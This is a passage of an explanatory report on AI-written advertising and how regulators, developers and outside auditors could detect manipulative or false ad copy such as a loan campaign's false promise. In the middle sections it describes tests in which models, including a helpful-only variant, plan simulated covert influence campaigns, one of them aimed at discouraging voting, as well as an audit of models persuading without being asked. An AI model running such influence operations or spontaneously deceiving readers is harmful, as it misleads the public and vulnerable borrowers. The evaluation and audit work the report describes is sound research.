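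Signatories must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. They list persuasion, deception and personalised targeting as its methods. They are concerned with models that greatly improve the ability to use these methods, "particularly through multi-turn interactions" and where people can't reasonably detect the influence.

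Some of this fits the loan campaign well. Deception alone is enough, even without personalised targeting, and the borrower can't detect why the software picked her. The word "particularly" also leaves room for one-way messages, although a developer with limited time will probably test conversations first. But "strategic" poorly describes four false sentences that nobody intended.

It is also unclear whether the campaign targets a large population. A single lender's 100,000 impressions may be too few, but a model that writes for thousands of advertisers could easily qualify. The factors the Code lists for developers to consider include how many business users and end-users a model has, counting users of products built on it, but not how many people only see its output. By that count, the loan campaign has one business user, the lender, and one end-user, the employee who uses the model. The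 list is not exhaustive, so a developer could also count the people who see the ads, but it is not required to.

The largest obstacle is that a systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can write "Apply today and debt collection stops". The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of one) in the training text. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

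6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations,

or about 7% of the threshold. Models of roughly this size learned to write more persuasive sales pitches in the experiment with simulated shoppers. Delivery models such as Meta's GEM probably fall outside the rules however much computing power they use, because they rank advertisements and can't do a wide range of other tasks. Meta also doesn't offer GEM to other companies as a model.

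OpenAI states in *Advancing Responsible AI Across Europe* that it contributed to the Code and endorsed it. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The same month, Google announced that it would sign and Meta announced that it would not. Meta must still show in some other way that its most advanced models comply with the Act.

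### Persuasion in the developers' own frameworks

OpenAI used to test its models for persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the abilities that could cause severe harm and the safeguards they require. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI stopped in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI limited the framework to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

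By those criteria, leaving out the loan campaign makes sense. Copywriters could always write false promises, so the risk is hardly new, and the harm builds up slowly, one borrower at a time. But the measures OpenAI named instead for persuasion mostly target politics, including limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of covert influence operations. Only the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, would obviously apply to a loan advertisement.

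In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi criticized the decision, objecting that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion on its list of risks for further research. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

OpenAI covered manipulation again in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the EU Code and a Californian law. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That view is reasonable for advertising, where the harm depends heavily on who sees the text.

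However, the Code calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers for all four listed risks, and OpenAI's document describes none for manipulation. The document is a public summary, so the version OpenAI gives the EU's AI Office may contain them. If it doesn't, OpenAI doesn't appear to be following the Code on this point. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also revising the Preparedness Framework in August, after a model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

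Google added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Under the April 2026 version (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026), a model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model". The change must also lead to additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

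Read literally, this excludes advertisements, because the borrower never interacts with the model. The comparison also favours the developer, since a lender without AI could have hired someone to write the same lie. The new version added lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. These might have suited advertising better, but Google set none for manipulation. It describes its research in this area as early-stage and may add thresholds later.

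According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for manipulation, but the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote to meet legal requirements does cover manipulation. OpenAI's voluntary framework and the one it wrote for regulators differ in the same way. The wording of the EU definition of manipulation could therefore strongly influence what these companies test.

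### Tests with simulated and recruited people

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tests AI manipulation on recruited participants (Google DeepMind, 2026). Researchers first measure each participant's attitude. They then randomly assign participants to a comparison group without AI, a group that uses a model explicitly steered to influence them, or a group that uses a model without explicit steering. Random assignment lets the researchers separate the model's influence from changes that would have happened anyway. Afterwards, they measure the participants' attitudes again, observe what they do, and explain the experiment to them. The researchers measure how often the model uses manipulative tactics and whether those tactics work.

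Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test that scores how well a model plans and runs a simulated covert influence campaign, with no real audience. Anthropic runs the test on a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. hugobowne's *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes an earlier version that gave the model tools for imitation social media platforms, with moderation and opposition. In one scenario, the model ran a fake grassroots campaign to discourage people from voting.

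The Opus 5.5 variant did better than its predecessor, Opus 5, and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1, another Claude model. The Mythos 5.1 variant had scored in the range Anthropic associates with the second tier of its manipulation scale. But Anthropic warned that the test appears saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Success in a simulation also doesn't show that real voters would have stayed home.

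This test resembles marketing more closely than a chat does, because the model has to reach an audience through a platform. In a commercial version, developers could ask a model to sell loans honestly on a simulated platform that rewards clicks, and count how often it makes false claims.

### The "Spontaneous Persuasion" audit

Those tests look for models that can persuade when someone wants them to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, examined whether models use persuasive techniques when nobody has asked them to. They took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and turned each post into a question. A language model played the user in 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional, and five models answered. Each combination ran once with minimal instructions and once with an instruction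 to be persuasive:

40 questions × 15 styles × 5 models × 2 instructions = 6,000 conversations.

Another model then labelled the replies using a list of 40 techniques. With minimal instructions, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 human comments on the same Reddit posts. The most common technique was the logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human comments. People relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony.

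The figure of nearly 100% is less alarming than it sounds, because if giving a reason counts as persuasion, almost any useful answer is persuasive. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a message can contain a technique without being persuasive, and they didn't measure whether readers changed their minds. A long AI reply also has more room for a technique than a short comment. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which labelled the replies, was one of the five models tested.

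Compared with the other instruction, telling models to be persuasive raised logical appeals to 77.4% of replies and selective framing by 18.4 percentage points. Replies that encouraged the user to reflect fell by 17.6 points, to 3.7%. A marketing tool usually instructs its model to persuade, so tests of a model's ordinary behaviour may be a poor guide to the advertising copy it writes. The audit's marketing questions don't fill this gap, because they came from people seeking marketing advice, not people looking at advertisements.

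### What the tests leave out

A chat can shift one person's opinion a lot, while an advertisement usually has very little effect on each viewer but reaches far more people. If an advertisement shown to 10 million people raises the share who apply for a loan from 0.50% to 0.55%, it produces 5,000 extra applications. An experiment would need about 330,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A laboratory study with a few thousand participants would almost certainly miss it.

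Testing one reply at a time also understates the effect of choosing the best of many. Suppose the click rates of the lender's 200 variants are normally distributed, with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The expected click rate of the best variant is then about 1.55%. A developer that tested typical output would measure 1%, but a campaign that found its best variant would get over 50% more clicks from the same model.

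Third, the tests omit personal data. An advertiser may add customer lists or purchase histories that the developer did not have during testing. Even a test that gave the model detailed profiles of its readers would not show how the loan campaign reaches people in debt, because the delivery system finds them after the model has written the ad.

Developers can't reproduce the whole pipeline before release, but they could test the writing stage more realistically. For example, a developer could give its model 50 truthful loan descriptions, request 200 advertisements from each, and check all 10,000 for false claims. If 2% contained false claims, the developer would find about 200 such advertisements, enough to tell whether the next version is noticeably better or worse. Under the Code, developers should consider "other software into which the model may be integrated" where they can reasonably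 foresee it, which provides a basis for such a test.

### What a developer can see after release

A marketing company usually reaches an outside model through an *application programming interface* (API), a connection that lets its software send requests and receive replies. The model's developer can see the requests and replies, but not which drafts were published or who saw them.

Contracts can further limit what a developer can see. Anthropic treats its commercial customers' content as confidential, and for eligible outside evaluations it uses a "zero data retention" setting that prevents storage. If a marketing company had a similar arrangement, the developer could still filter each request automatically as it arrived, but could not later search 50 lenders' drafts for the same false promise. Anthropic has completed an internal report on how changes to its retention policies could improve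 its safeguards.

A developer that also owns the advertising platform can see much more:

| Can the developer find out... | Outside developer that keeps logs | Outside developer that keeps nothing | Google, if its own tools write and deliver the advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| what the model wrote? | Yes | Only during the request | Yes |
| whether other lenders got the same false promise? | Yes, among customers whose logs it can search | No | Yes, among its advertisers |
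| which variants ran? | No | No | Yes |
| who saw and clicked them? | No | No | Yes |
| whether borrowers lost money? | No | No | Rarely |

The Code takes account of this difference. A signatory that builds its own model into its own products commits to monitoring the model there as well. Since Google uses Gemini throughout its advertising business, its monitoring of Gemini should cover advertisements. But the purpose of this monitoring is to find out whether a systemic risk has become unacceptable, so Google could meet the commitment without counting false loan advertisements.

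### Usage policies and enforcement

Developers also set rules for their customers. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Psychological Manipulation and Deceptive Content*, Anthropic bans influence operations and large-scale disinformation, and expects companies that build on its models to prevent them. Anthropic can slow, suspend or permanently end a violator's access. OpenAI points its business customers to the practices that Article 5 of the AI Act bans and says it has technical safeguards.

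Developers accept advertising as a use of their AI systems and help businesses do it. Anthropic sells a package that connects Claude to tools such as HubSpot's marketing software and the design service Canva. A rule against deception would cover the lender's false promise, but the developer would first have to notice it among many harmless requests for advertising copy.

The enforcement cases that AI developers publish are more dramatic than ordinary advertising. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, which include influence operations, scams and fraud, and surveillance, but not ordinary advertising. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so it may also have acted against deceptive marketers without reporting it publicly.

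### The case against control at the model

The best argument for AI developers leaving oversight of advertising to others is that manipulation and ordinary copywriting can look identical in a prompt. "Write 200 versions of this headline for people with several debts" is a normal request from either an honest or a predatory lender. The developer can't check a shop's stock to see whether "Only two left" is true, and it doesn't know whether the advertiser will aim the text at people in arrears.

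An automatic detector would also produce many false alarms. Suppose one in every 1,000 advertising requests is manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. In a million requests, it would flag 900 manipulative ones and 49,950 legitimate ones, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be right. If the developer blocked every flagged request, it would mostly block honest businesses. Human reviewers would need far more context than the prompt contains.

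This is a convincing argument against asking developers to judge every advertiser's intentions, but a weaker one against asking them to correct claims that are false whoever makes them. A developer can train its model not to promise that applying for a loan stops debt collection without knowing anything about the lender. The vendor can better check claims that depend on the product, because it can compare a draft with the advertiser's own page, as Baidu does.

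Someone determined to deceive people could avoid the correction by switching to a small open model, but the lender in the loan campaign would have no reason to, because it never wanted the false sentence.

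## Auditing from outside

Researchers who work for neither the platform nor the model's developer don't have access to internal logs, but they can buy advertisements, search public archives, set up test accounts and ask volunteers to share what they see. If any of these methods could measure the loan campaign's effect on borrowers, the premise that outsiders cannot measure it would be false.

### Buying matched advertisements

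In a *paired-advertisement audit*, researchers buy two advertisements that differ in one respect, run them at the same time for the same audience, and compare who sees each one. They need only an ordinary advertiser's account and the totals that the platform reports to any customer.

A single advertisement would prove little. If the haulage firm's advertisement reached mostly men, that might be because more men were online that day or because other advertisers had outbid the firm for women. When two advertisements run side by side, the available audience and the rival bids are the same for both, so neither explanation can account for a difference in the share of men they reach.

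Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, developed the method on Facebook, where they spent over $8,500 on advertisements. To measure the effect of the market alone, they kept the advertisement the same and changed only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at very low budgets and under 45% male at high ones. The likely reason is that advertisers compete harder for women, so an advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions to reach them.

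The researchers then kept the budget constant and changed the content. Advertisements about bodybuilding could reach an audience over 80% male, and ones about cosmetics an audience over 90% female. Viewers might have caused some of this difference, since the software can learn from who clicks. To rule this out, the researchers made pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but the file still contained the picture. Delivery still differed depending on the hidden picture. Viewers couldn't have reacted to a picture they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had probably classified the image and predicted who would like it.

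In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female. A platform could reply that more men are qualified to cut timber. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) addressed this objection by pairing two driving jobs that need similar qualifications: delivering pizza for Domino's, which more men do, and delivering groceries for Instacart, which more women do.

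To see how such a comparison works, suppose each advertisement reaches 1,000 people, of whom 60% are men for Domino's and 50% for Instacart. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.022,

so the ten-point gap is about 4.5 standard errors, far too large to be chance. In the real experiment, the researchers found a significant skew by gender on Facebook and none on LinkedIn. LinkedIn's delivery may be more even, or its skew may have been too small to detect.

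Researchers have more recently turned from finding skew to testing remedies. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the same advertisement with and without a correction system that Meta introduced under a settlement over housing advertisements. The system brought delivery closer to the makeup of the eligible audience, but it raised the cost of reaching each person. Splitting the budget between separate campaigns for each group reached more people in every group and cost less.

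Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tried a version of this with a US state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google Search. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but Google delivered its advertisements disproportionately to users it had labelled male. Comparing the audience with the state's population can show that a campaign missed its goal but not why, because more men may have searched for such help.

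Google has no gender label for some users, and advertisers can't target that group directly. The researchers designed a budget split that included these users and reduced the skew at a lower cost than finer demographic targeting. Their audit is practical for a public agency because it doesn't need the voter records that academic auditors use, which agencies can seldom obtain. However, it depends on labels supplied by the company being audited.

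For the loan campaign, an auditor could buy two truthful loan advertisements, one with the lender's headline and one that mentions calls from debt collectors. The platform would report the age, gender and location of the people reached, but not whether they were in arrears. Ali and colleagues had the same problem with race, so they uploaded lists of voters in which the white voters lived in one set of regions and the Black voters in another, and inferred race from location. To do this for debt, an auditor would need lists of people in arrears, which creditors are unlikely to share.

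Even with such lists, the audit would cover only the auditor's advertisements, not the lender's. It could show that the system tends to deliver advertisements mentioning collectors to people in debt, but not how many borrowers saw the four false variants. A careful researcher would not publish the false promise to find out.

### Why a platform's A/B tests mislead

Marketers compare advertisements too, usually to learn which message works better. In a platform's *A/B test*, the software randomly divides users into two groups and makes version A available to one group and version B to the other. The delivery system then selects which users in each group see the advertisement, and it selects differently for each version. The test therefore resembles a randomised experiment, but only the division into groups is random. Braun and Schwartz (2024) call this *divergent delivery* in *Where A-B Testing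 Goes Wrong*.

Suppose the lender tests two truthful texts, and the software shows text A mostly to a different crowd from text B:

| | Click rate, people in arrears | Click rate, everyone else | Share of impressions going to people in arrears | Click rate in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 3.0% | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0% |
| Text B | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10% | 1.3% |

Text B does better with both groups, but text A leads by about 50% in the report. The lender would drop the better text because the software had shown it to people less interested in loans.

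*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) is the only large measurement of this problem, and four of its five authors work for Meta, one of them part-time. It compares the two audiences in each of 181,890 A/B tests on 86 characteristics, most of them drawn from the numerical profile that Meta uses to rank advertisements. In 22% of the comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. For gender, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations would be roughly the difference between an audience that is 55% male and one that is 45% male.

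By contrast, only 0.16% of the differences were that large in *lift tests*, which withhold the advertisement from a random control group. The delivery system selects people in both groups in the same way, and only then replaces the control group's advertisement with the next best one. This gives a sound estimate of what the campaign added, but an outsider can't run a lift test on the lender's campaign.

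Burtch and colleagues argue that divergent delivery is intentional and useful because an advertiser wants to know how each version will perform when the software chooses the audience. That is reasonable for someone deciding which advertisement to buy, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether people respond to a false promise. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) explains that the problem is presenting the results as if they came from balanced experiments.

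Advertisers can reduce the problem by giving both versions identical objectives, targeting, budgets, bids and placements. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in tests set up this way, but only three of the 181,890 tests qualified, and a search over two years found 17 more.

The same flaw may affect the data that Meta used to train AdLlama. Identical targeting doesn't guarantee identical audiences, so some texts may have won because the software showed them to keener people. A model trained on those results would learn the delivery system's choice of audience as well as what persuades people.

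### Scanning the repositories

An auditor can study other companies' advertisements by searching public archives. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) describes a scan by Resemble AI, which sells software for detecting synthetic media. In September 2026, Resemble searched Meta's Ad Library for 509 company names and ran the images and videos it found through its own detector.

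The detector flagged 3,379 of 37,768 files, or 8.9%, as AI-made or manipulated. Only two of the flagged files came from advertisements whose text mentioned AI. Of the fakes that Resemble labelled, it classified 70% as photorealistic, and 46% showed a person. It also checked 971 files for metadata about their origin and found none.

The 8.9% depends on a detector whose errors no one outside the company appears to have tested on these advertisements. Small changes in its accuracy would matter a great deal:

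| Genuine files wrongly flagged | AI-made files correctly flagged | True share of AI-made files that would produce 8.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 11.5% |
| 1% | 90% | 8.9% |
| 5% | 90% | 4.6% |

In the last row, more than half of the flagged files would be genuine. Resemble calls every rate "a floor" because it didn't check the sound in its main collection. In a smaller collection of betting and cryptocurrency advertisements, sound alone revealed 62 of 142 fakes. But the rates are a floor only if the detector rarely flags genuine files. Resemble also has a commercial interest in finding many fakes.

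The sample isn't typical of advertising either. A search for a brand's name also returns shops, influencers and scam pages that use the name. Resemble sorted these into separate groups, and its main figures for brands are based on 28,463 files from 389 of the 509 companies.

Finding only two disclosures doesn't mean that 3,377 files broke the law. New York's rule covers only synthetic performers, and the EU's covers only some kinds of AI-made content. Resemble also looked for disclosures in the advertisement's text, while Meta puts them elsewhere. A June 2026 update to *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products* (Pavón, 2025) announces an "About this ad" page, which people open from a menu on the advertisement. A search of the text would miss a disclosure on that page, and most people scrolling past would miss it too. The missing metadata is also weak evidence of a violation, because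 providers of older systems had until December to start marking their output.

Nobody can fully repeat the scan because Meta removes US commercial advertisements from its public ad library once they stop running. For the same reason, Resemble could not determine where most of the advertisements had appeared.

For the loan campaign, scanning the text of the advertisements would work better than scanning the images. A researcher could search every lender's advertisements for promises to stop debt collection without deciding whether a model wrote them.

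In the EU and the UK, Meta also publishes how many people an advertisement reached, so a scan can measure reach as well as count advertisements. EMARKETER's *Bogus health ads surge across Facebook, hitting EU users* describes an investigation by the research group Reset Tech into advertisements that made unfounded medical claims for 390 products. The group collected 350,549 such advertisements on Facebook, with a total EU reach of almost 878 million, according to a Social Science Research Council page. That total exceeds the EU's population, so it must count many people more than once.

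Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers* describes a smaller scan, which found 4,215 Meta advertisements for services that use AI to undress people in photographs. These advertisements reached 359,547 users in the EU and the UK. Reset Tech's collection contained about 83 times as many advertisements but had about 2,400 times the reach, so comparing only the number of advertisements would badly understate the difference in reach.

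### Twenty variants or five impressions

The same problem arises within a single campaign. An auditor who reads 20 of the 200 variants at random has the same chance as the lender's employee of missing all four false ones:

(180 × 179 × 178 × 177) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) = 65%.

This chance doesn't depend on how often the platform showed each variant. Now suppose she draws five impressions at random from everything the platform showed. Her chance of missing the false claim depends on how far the delivery loop has shifted impressions towards the variants that people click:

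| Adjustments so far | False variants' share of impressions | Chance that five random impressions miss them | Chance that 20 random variants miss them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 90% | 65% |
| 1 | 6% | 74% | 65% |
| 2 | 16% | 43% | 65% |
| 3 | 36% | 11% | 65% |
| 4 | 62% | 0.8% | 65% |

At the start of the campaign, checking the 20 variants works better than checking five impressions, mainly because the sample is larger. After four adjustments, an auditor who checks five impressions is very unlikely to miss the falsehood. Sampling impressions works best when the software has spread the falsehood widely, which is also when the auditor most needs to find it. If people avoided the false variants, she would probably miss them, but few borrowers would have seen them.

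Auditors of AI-made advertising therefore need impressions rather than files. If an archive gives the reach of each variant, an auditor can roughly approximate a sample of impressions by drawing variants in proportion to how many people they reached. If the archive groups all 200 variants under one entry, or gives no reach, she has only files. A paired-advertisement audit produces many impressions, but only of the auditor's own advertisements. To get impressions of other companies' advertisements directly, she has to look at what a platform shows to particular accounts.

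### Accounts that imitate users

In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok complied with the EU ban on using profiling to target advertising at minors. They set up pairs of automated accounts with the same gender, location and interest. One account in each pair was aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. During a day of preparation, each account searched for its topic and then watched, liked and saved matching videos. The accounts then used TikTok for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025, with a language model choosing which videos each one watched.

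The researchers dropped a pair of accounts interested in politics, whose videos were hard to classify, and kept three pairs interested in beauty, fitness and gaming. TikTok showed these six accounts 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising. A second model sorted the advertising into three kinds: advertisements that TikTok was paid to show, promotions labelled by the creator, and unlabelled promotions. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model on the kind of advertising in about 90% of them.

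The adult accounts saw 515 paid advertisements, while the minors' accounts saw only 28. The fitness pair differed most, with 301 for the adult and none for the minor. Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok's paid advertising complies with the ban. The difference in volume supports this conclusion, but the evidence on profiling is limited. Four of the minors' 28 paid advertisements (14%) matched their interests, compared with 21% for the adults. With so few advertisements, the true rate for minors could plausibly be from about 5% to 32%.

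The unlabelled promotions gave a much clearer result. Of the 223 that the minors saw, 204 (91%) matched their interests. The legal ban doesn't cover these videos, because nobody paid TikTok to show them. Solarova and colleagues treat the match as profiled advertising, which fairly describes what the minors saw. But the experiment doesn't show that TikTok's software favours videos because they are commercial. An account that likes only fitness videos will be shown more fitness videos, and many of those promote something.

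An auditor could adapt this design to loans. One account in each pair would tap advertisements about debt, and the other would ignore them. If the first account then saw far more loan advertisements, with bolder promises, the auditor would have good evidence that the taps had caused the difference. She would also have her own copies of the advertisements, which matter because archives lose material. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared what test accounts had seen on TikTok and Instagram with what the platforms' research interfaces returned months later, and found that posts that had since become unavailable were missing.

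However, the delivery system may recognise a real borrower by her purchases, her visits to other websites and years of activity, none of which a new test account can easily imitate. The auditor sees real advertisements delivered to an invented person, and so learns how the software responds to a particular pattern of behaviour but not how many people in arrears saw the false claim. Such studies are also small, because the researchers must keep platforms from blocking the accounts and pay for the computers that analyse the videos. Six accounts that see nine paid advertisements an hour, as the TikTok accounts did on average, could easily miss one small lender's advertisements.

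### Volunteers who share what they see

In *data donation*, volunteers let researchers record the advertisements on their screens. *The Australian Ad Observatory Technical and Data Report* (Angus, Obeid and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that began in October 2021. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements from their Facebook feeds, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. They also gave their age, gender, income, education and other details, but not their names.

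During 2022 the project recorded 728,925 impressions of 279,450 different advertisements. By the end of its first phase in March 2024, it had collected 328,107 different advertisements from 1,909 participants, according to the ADM+S Centre, the Australian research centre that runs it. During the 2022 federal election, the project detected an advertisement that displayed the logos of three parties without properly disclosing who was behind it. Journalists traced it to a One Nation candidate, and the party then withdrew its support for the candidate.

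The recorded explanations also let researchers see what platforms tell people across a whole population. Facebook's explanations mostly mentioned age, gender and location, and interests came third.

The volunteers were not a random sample. Many had heard of the project through Australia's public broadcaster, and they were better educated and more left-leaning than the general population. The extension worked only on computers, so it missed everything they saw on their phones. One volunteer supplied 25,788 impressions, about 3.5% of the year's total, while a third of those who signed up could supply none because Facebook served them a version of the page that the extension couldn't read.

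Facebook disguised advertisements in the page's code, which companies do to defeat ad blockers. This also stopped the extension from recognising advertisements, and the project lost data in July, September and October 2022.

Newer projects avoid some of these problems by recording phone screens. *Charting the Rise of Third-Party Social Media Advertising* (Bruns, 2025) describes a tool that captures only the advertisements on a screen. More than 100 people were paid to use it during Australia's 2025 election. Political advertisements made up 5% of those captured on Facebook, 2% on Instagram and almost none on TikTok. An advertising archive can't provide such percentages for individual people's feeds because it doesn't record what else each person saw. According to the ADM+S Centre's *Research seeking young Australians to take part in a digital advertising study* (2025), the Observatory's second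 phase covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube and has recruited people aged 16 to 24 with Android phones.

Privacy limits what these recordings can contain. In *Unhealthy Digital Marketing Among Aboriginal People in Australia*, participants recorded about a third of their usual screen time on two days. They could delete recordings before sending them, and the researchers asked them to pause recording during private activities such as financial transactions. These protections are sensible, but in a study of loan advertising, people ashamed of their debts might delete the recordings that show loan advertisements.

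Of the four methods, only data donation shows what real people see from advertisers the researchers don't control. Its main weakness for the loan campaign is scale. Germany has about 70 million adults, so the campaign's 100,000 impressions amount to one for every 700 adults. A panel of 2,000 typical adults, recorded all day on every device, would see about three impressions on average. Even with false variants making up 62% of impressions, the panel would have a 17% chance of recording none of them. If it recorded only a fifth of what its members saw, that chance would rise to about 70%, and the auditor would need around 17,000 volunteers to bring it down to 5%. If the software concentrated on people in arrears and the panel had too few of them, the chance of missing the false variants would be higher still.

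But if the same tool had written the same promise for 50 lenders of this size, about 340 volunteers would be enough. Panels are therefore better at catching a faulty tool or a very large advertiser than a single small lender.

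## Inspection from inside: logs, controlled experiments and legal access

A platform's records cover every impression, so an inspector with access to them would not need 17,000 volunteers. The closest precedent for this is a settlement between Meta and the US Justice Department over housing advertisements.

### Meta's housing settlement

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing by race, sex and several other characteristics. According to the department, Meta used information related to people's sex and race to predict which advertisements were relevant to them. As a result, the people who saw a housing advertisement differed from the people its advertiser had targeted. The two sides settled within a week. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed, according to the department's page on the case, *United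 States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta now earns about that much from advertising every 15 seconds. The settlement also required Meta to change its delivery system, which was more important than the penalty.

Meta had already restricted targeting by gender, age and postcode for these advertisements, but it acknowledges that people's interests and activity could still affect who saw them. To address this, it launched the *Variance Reduction System* (VRS) in the United States in 2023.

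VRS starts from the *eligible audience*, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advertisement on Meta in the past 30 days. From a sample of about 6,000 of these people, it calculates each group's share of all the impressions the audience received in that time. It then compares this with the group's share of the impressions of the housing advertisement itself:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

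Suppose women receive 50% of the eligible audience's impressions but 62% of the impressions of an advertisement for a flat. The variance is ½ × (12% + 12%) = 12%, the share of the advertisement's impressions that would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience's split.

VRS moves them by changing the advertiser's bids. If the flat's advertisement is worth 10 cents in the auction to show an advertisement to a particular man, and a rival's is worth 12, the flat's loses. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.3, the flat's advertisement is worth 13 cents and wins. Imana and colleagues explain that the model that chooses whether to raise or lower a bid receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance measurement, but not the viewer's sex or race. It predicts which adjustment will reduce the variance.

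Meta takes people's sex from their profiles but keeps no record of their race. It estimates race from surnames and the racial makeup of neighbourhoods, then adds random noise to each group's totals so that nobody can identify an individual from them.

### The targets and the reviewer's findings

Meta and the department agreed on the percentage of housing advertisements that must stay within a variance of 10% and of 5%. They also chose a consulting firm, Guidehouse, to check the results every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these figures for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions between May and August 2024:

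| Variance | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 91.7% of advertisements | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and by wider margins than before. Guidehouse had earlier reported that 81.3% of advertisements with at least 300 impressions were within the 10% limit for estimated race, just above the target of 80.1%. By the summer of 2024, the figure was 83.8%.

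Guidehouse did its own calculations from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement, and its results matched Meta's to the decimal. The match shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but an error in the totals would have affected both sets of figures. Guidehouse had no data on individual users from the period, so it tested Meta's sampling and race estimates on an artificial dataset.

The results of that test were sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group. For advertisements with few impressions, the privacy noise could also make delivery look more even than it was, because Meta rounds negative counts up to zero. Guidehouse made six observations about weaknesses of this kind and concluded that none affected Meta's compliance.

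### Meeting the targets without helping anyone

The targets are based on impressions rather than people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advertisement that has zero variance even though a hundred men see it once each and one woman sees it a hundred times.

The published figures also count every advertisement equally, however many impressions it receives. Meta is allowed to leave 19% of housing advertisements above the 10% limit for race, and it could choose the ones with the most impressions. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, which Imana and colleagues used as a stand-in, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta selects advertisements this way, but nobody could detect it from the published figures.

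A third weakness is *levelling down*. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) points out that Meta can meet the targets by showing an advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group without showing it to more people outside that group. The outside test by Imana and colleagues suggests this happens. Across 36 pairs of advertisements, VRS reduced the number of people reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of six comparisons for a hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement.

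The same test found that VRS reduced the variance for race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 comparisons. The finding is a little circular because the researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares and estimated them by averaging the delivery of the advertisements with VRS switched on. But delivery is unlikely to have been so consistent across golf, hair products and university courses if VRS did nothing.

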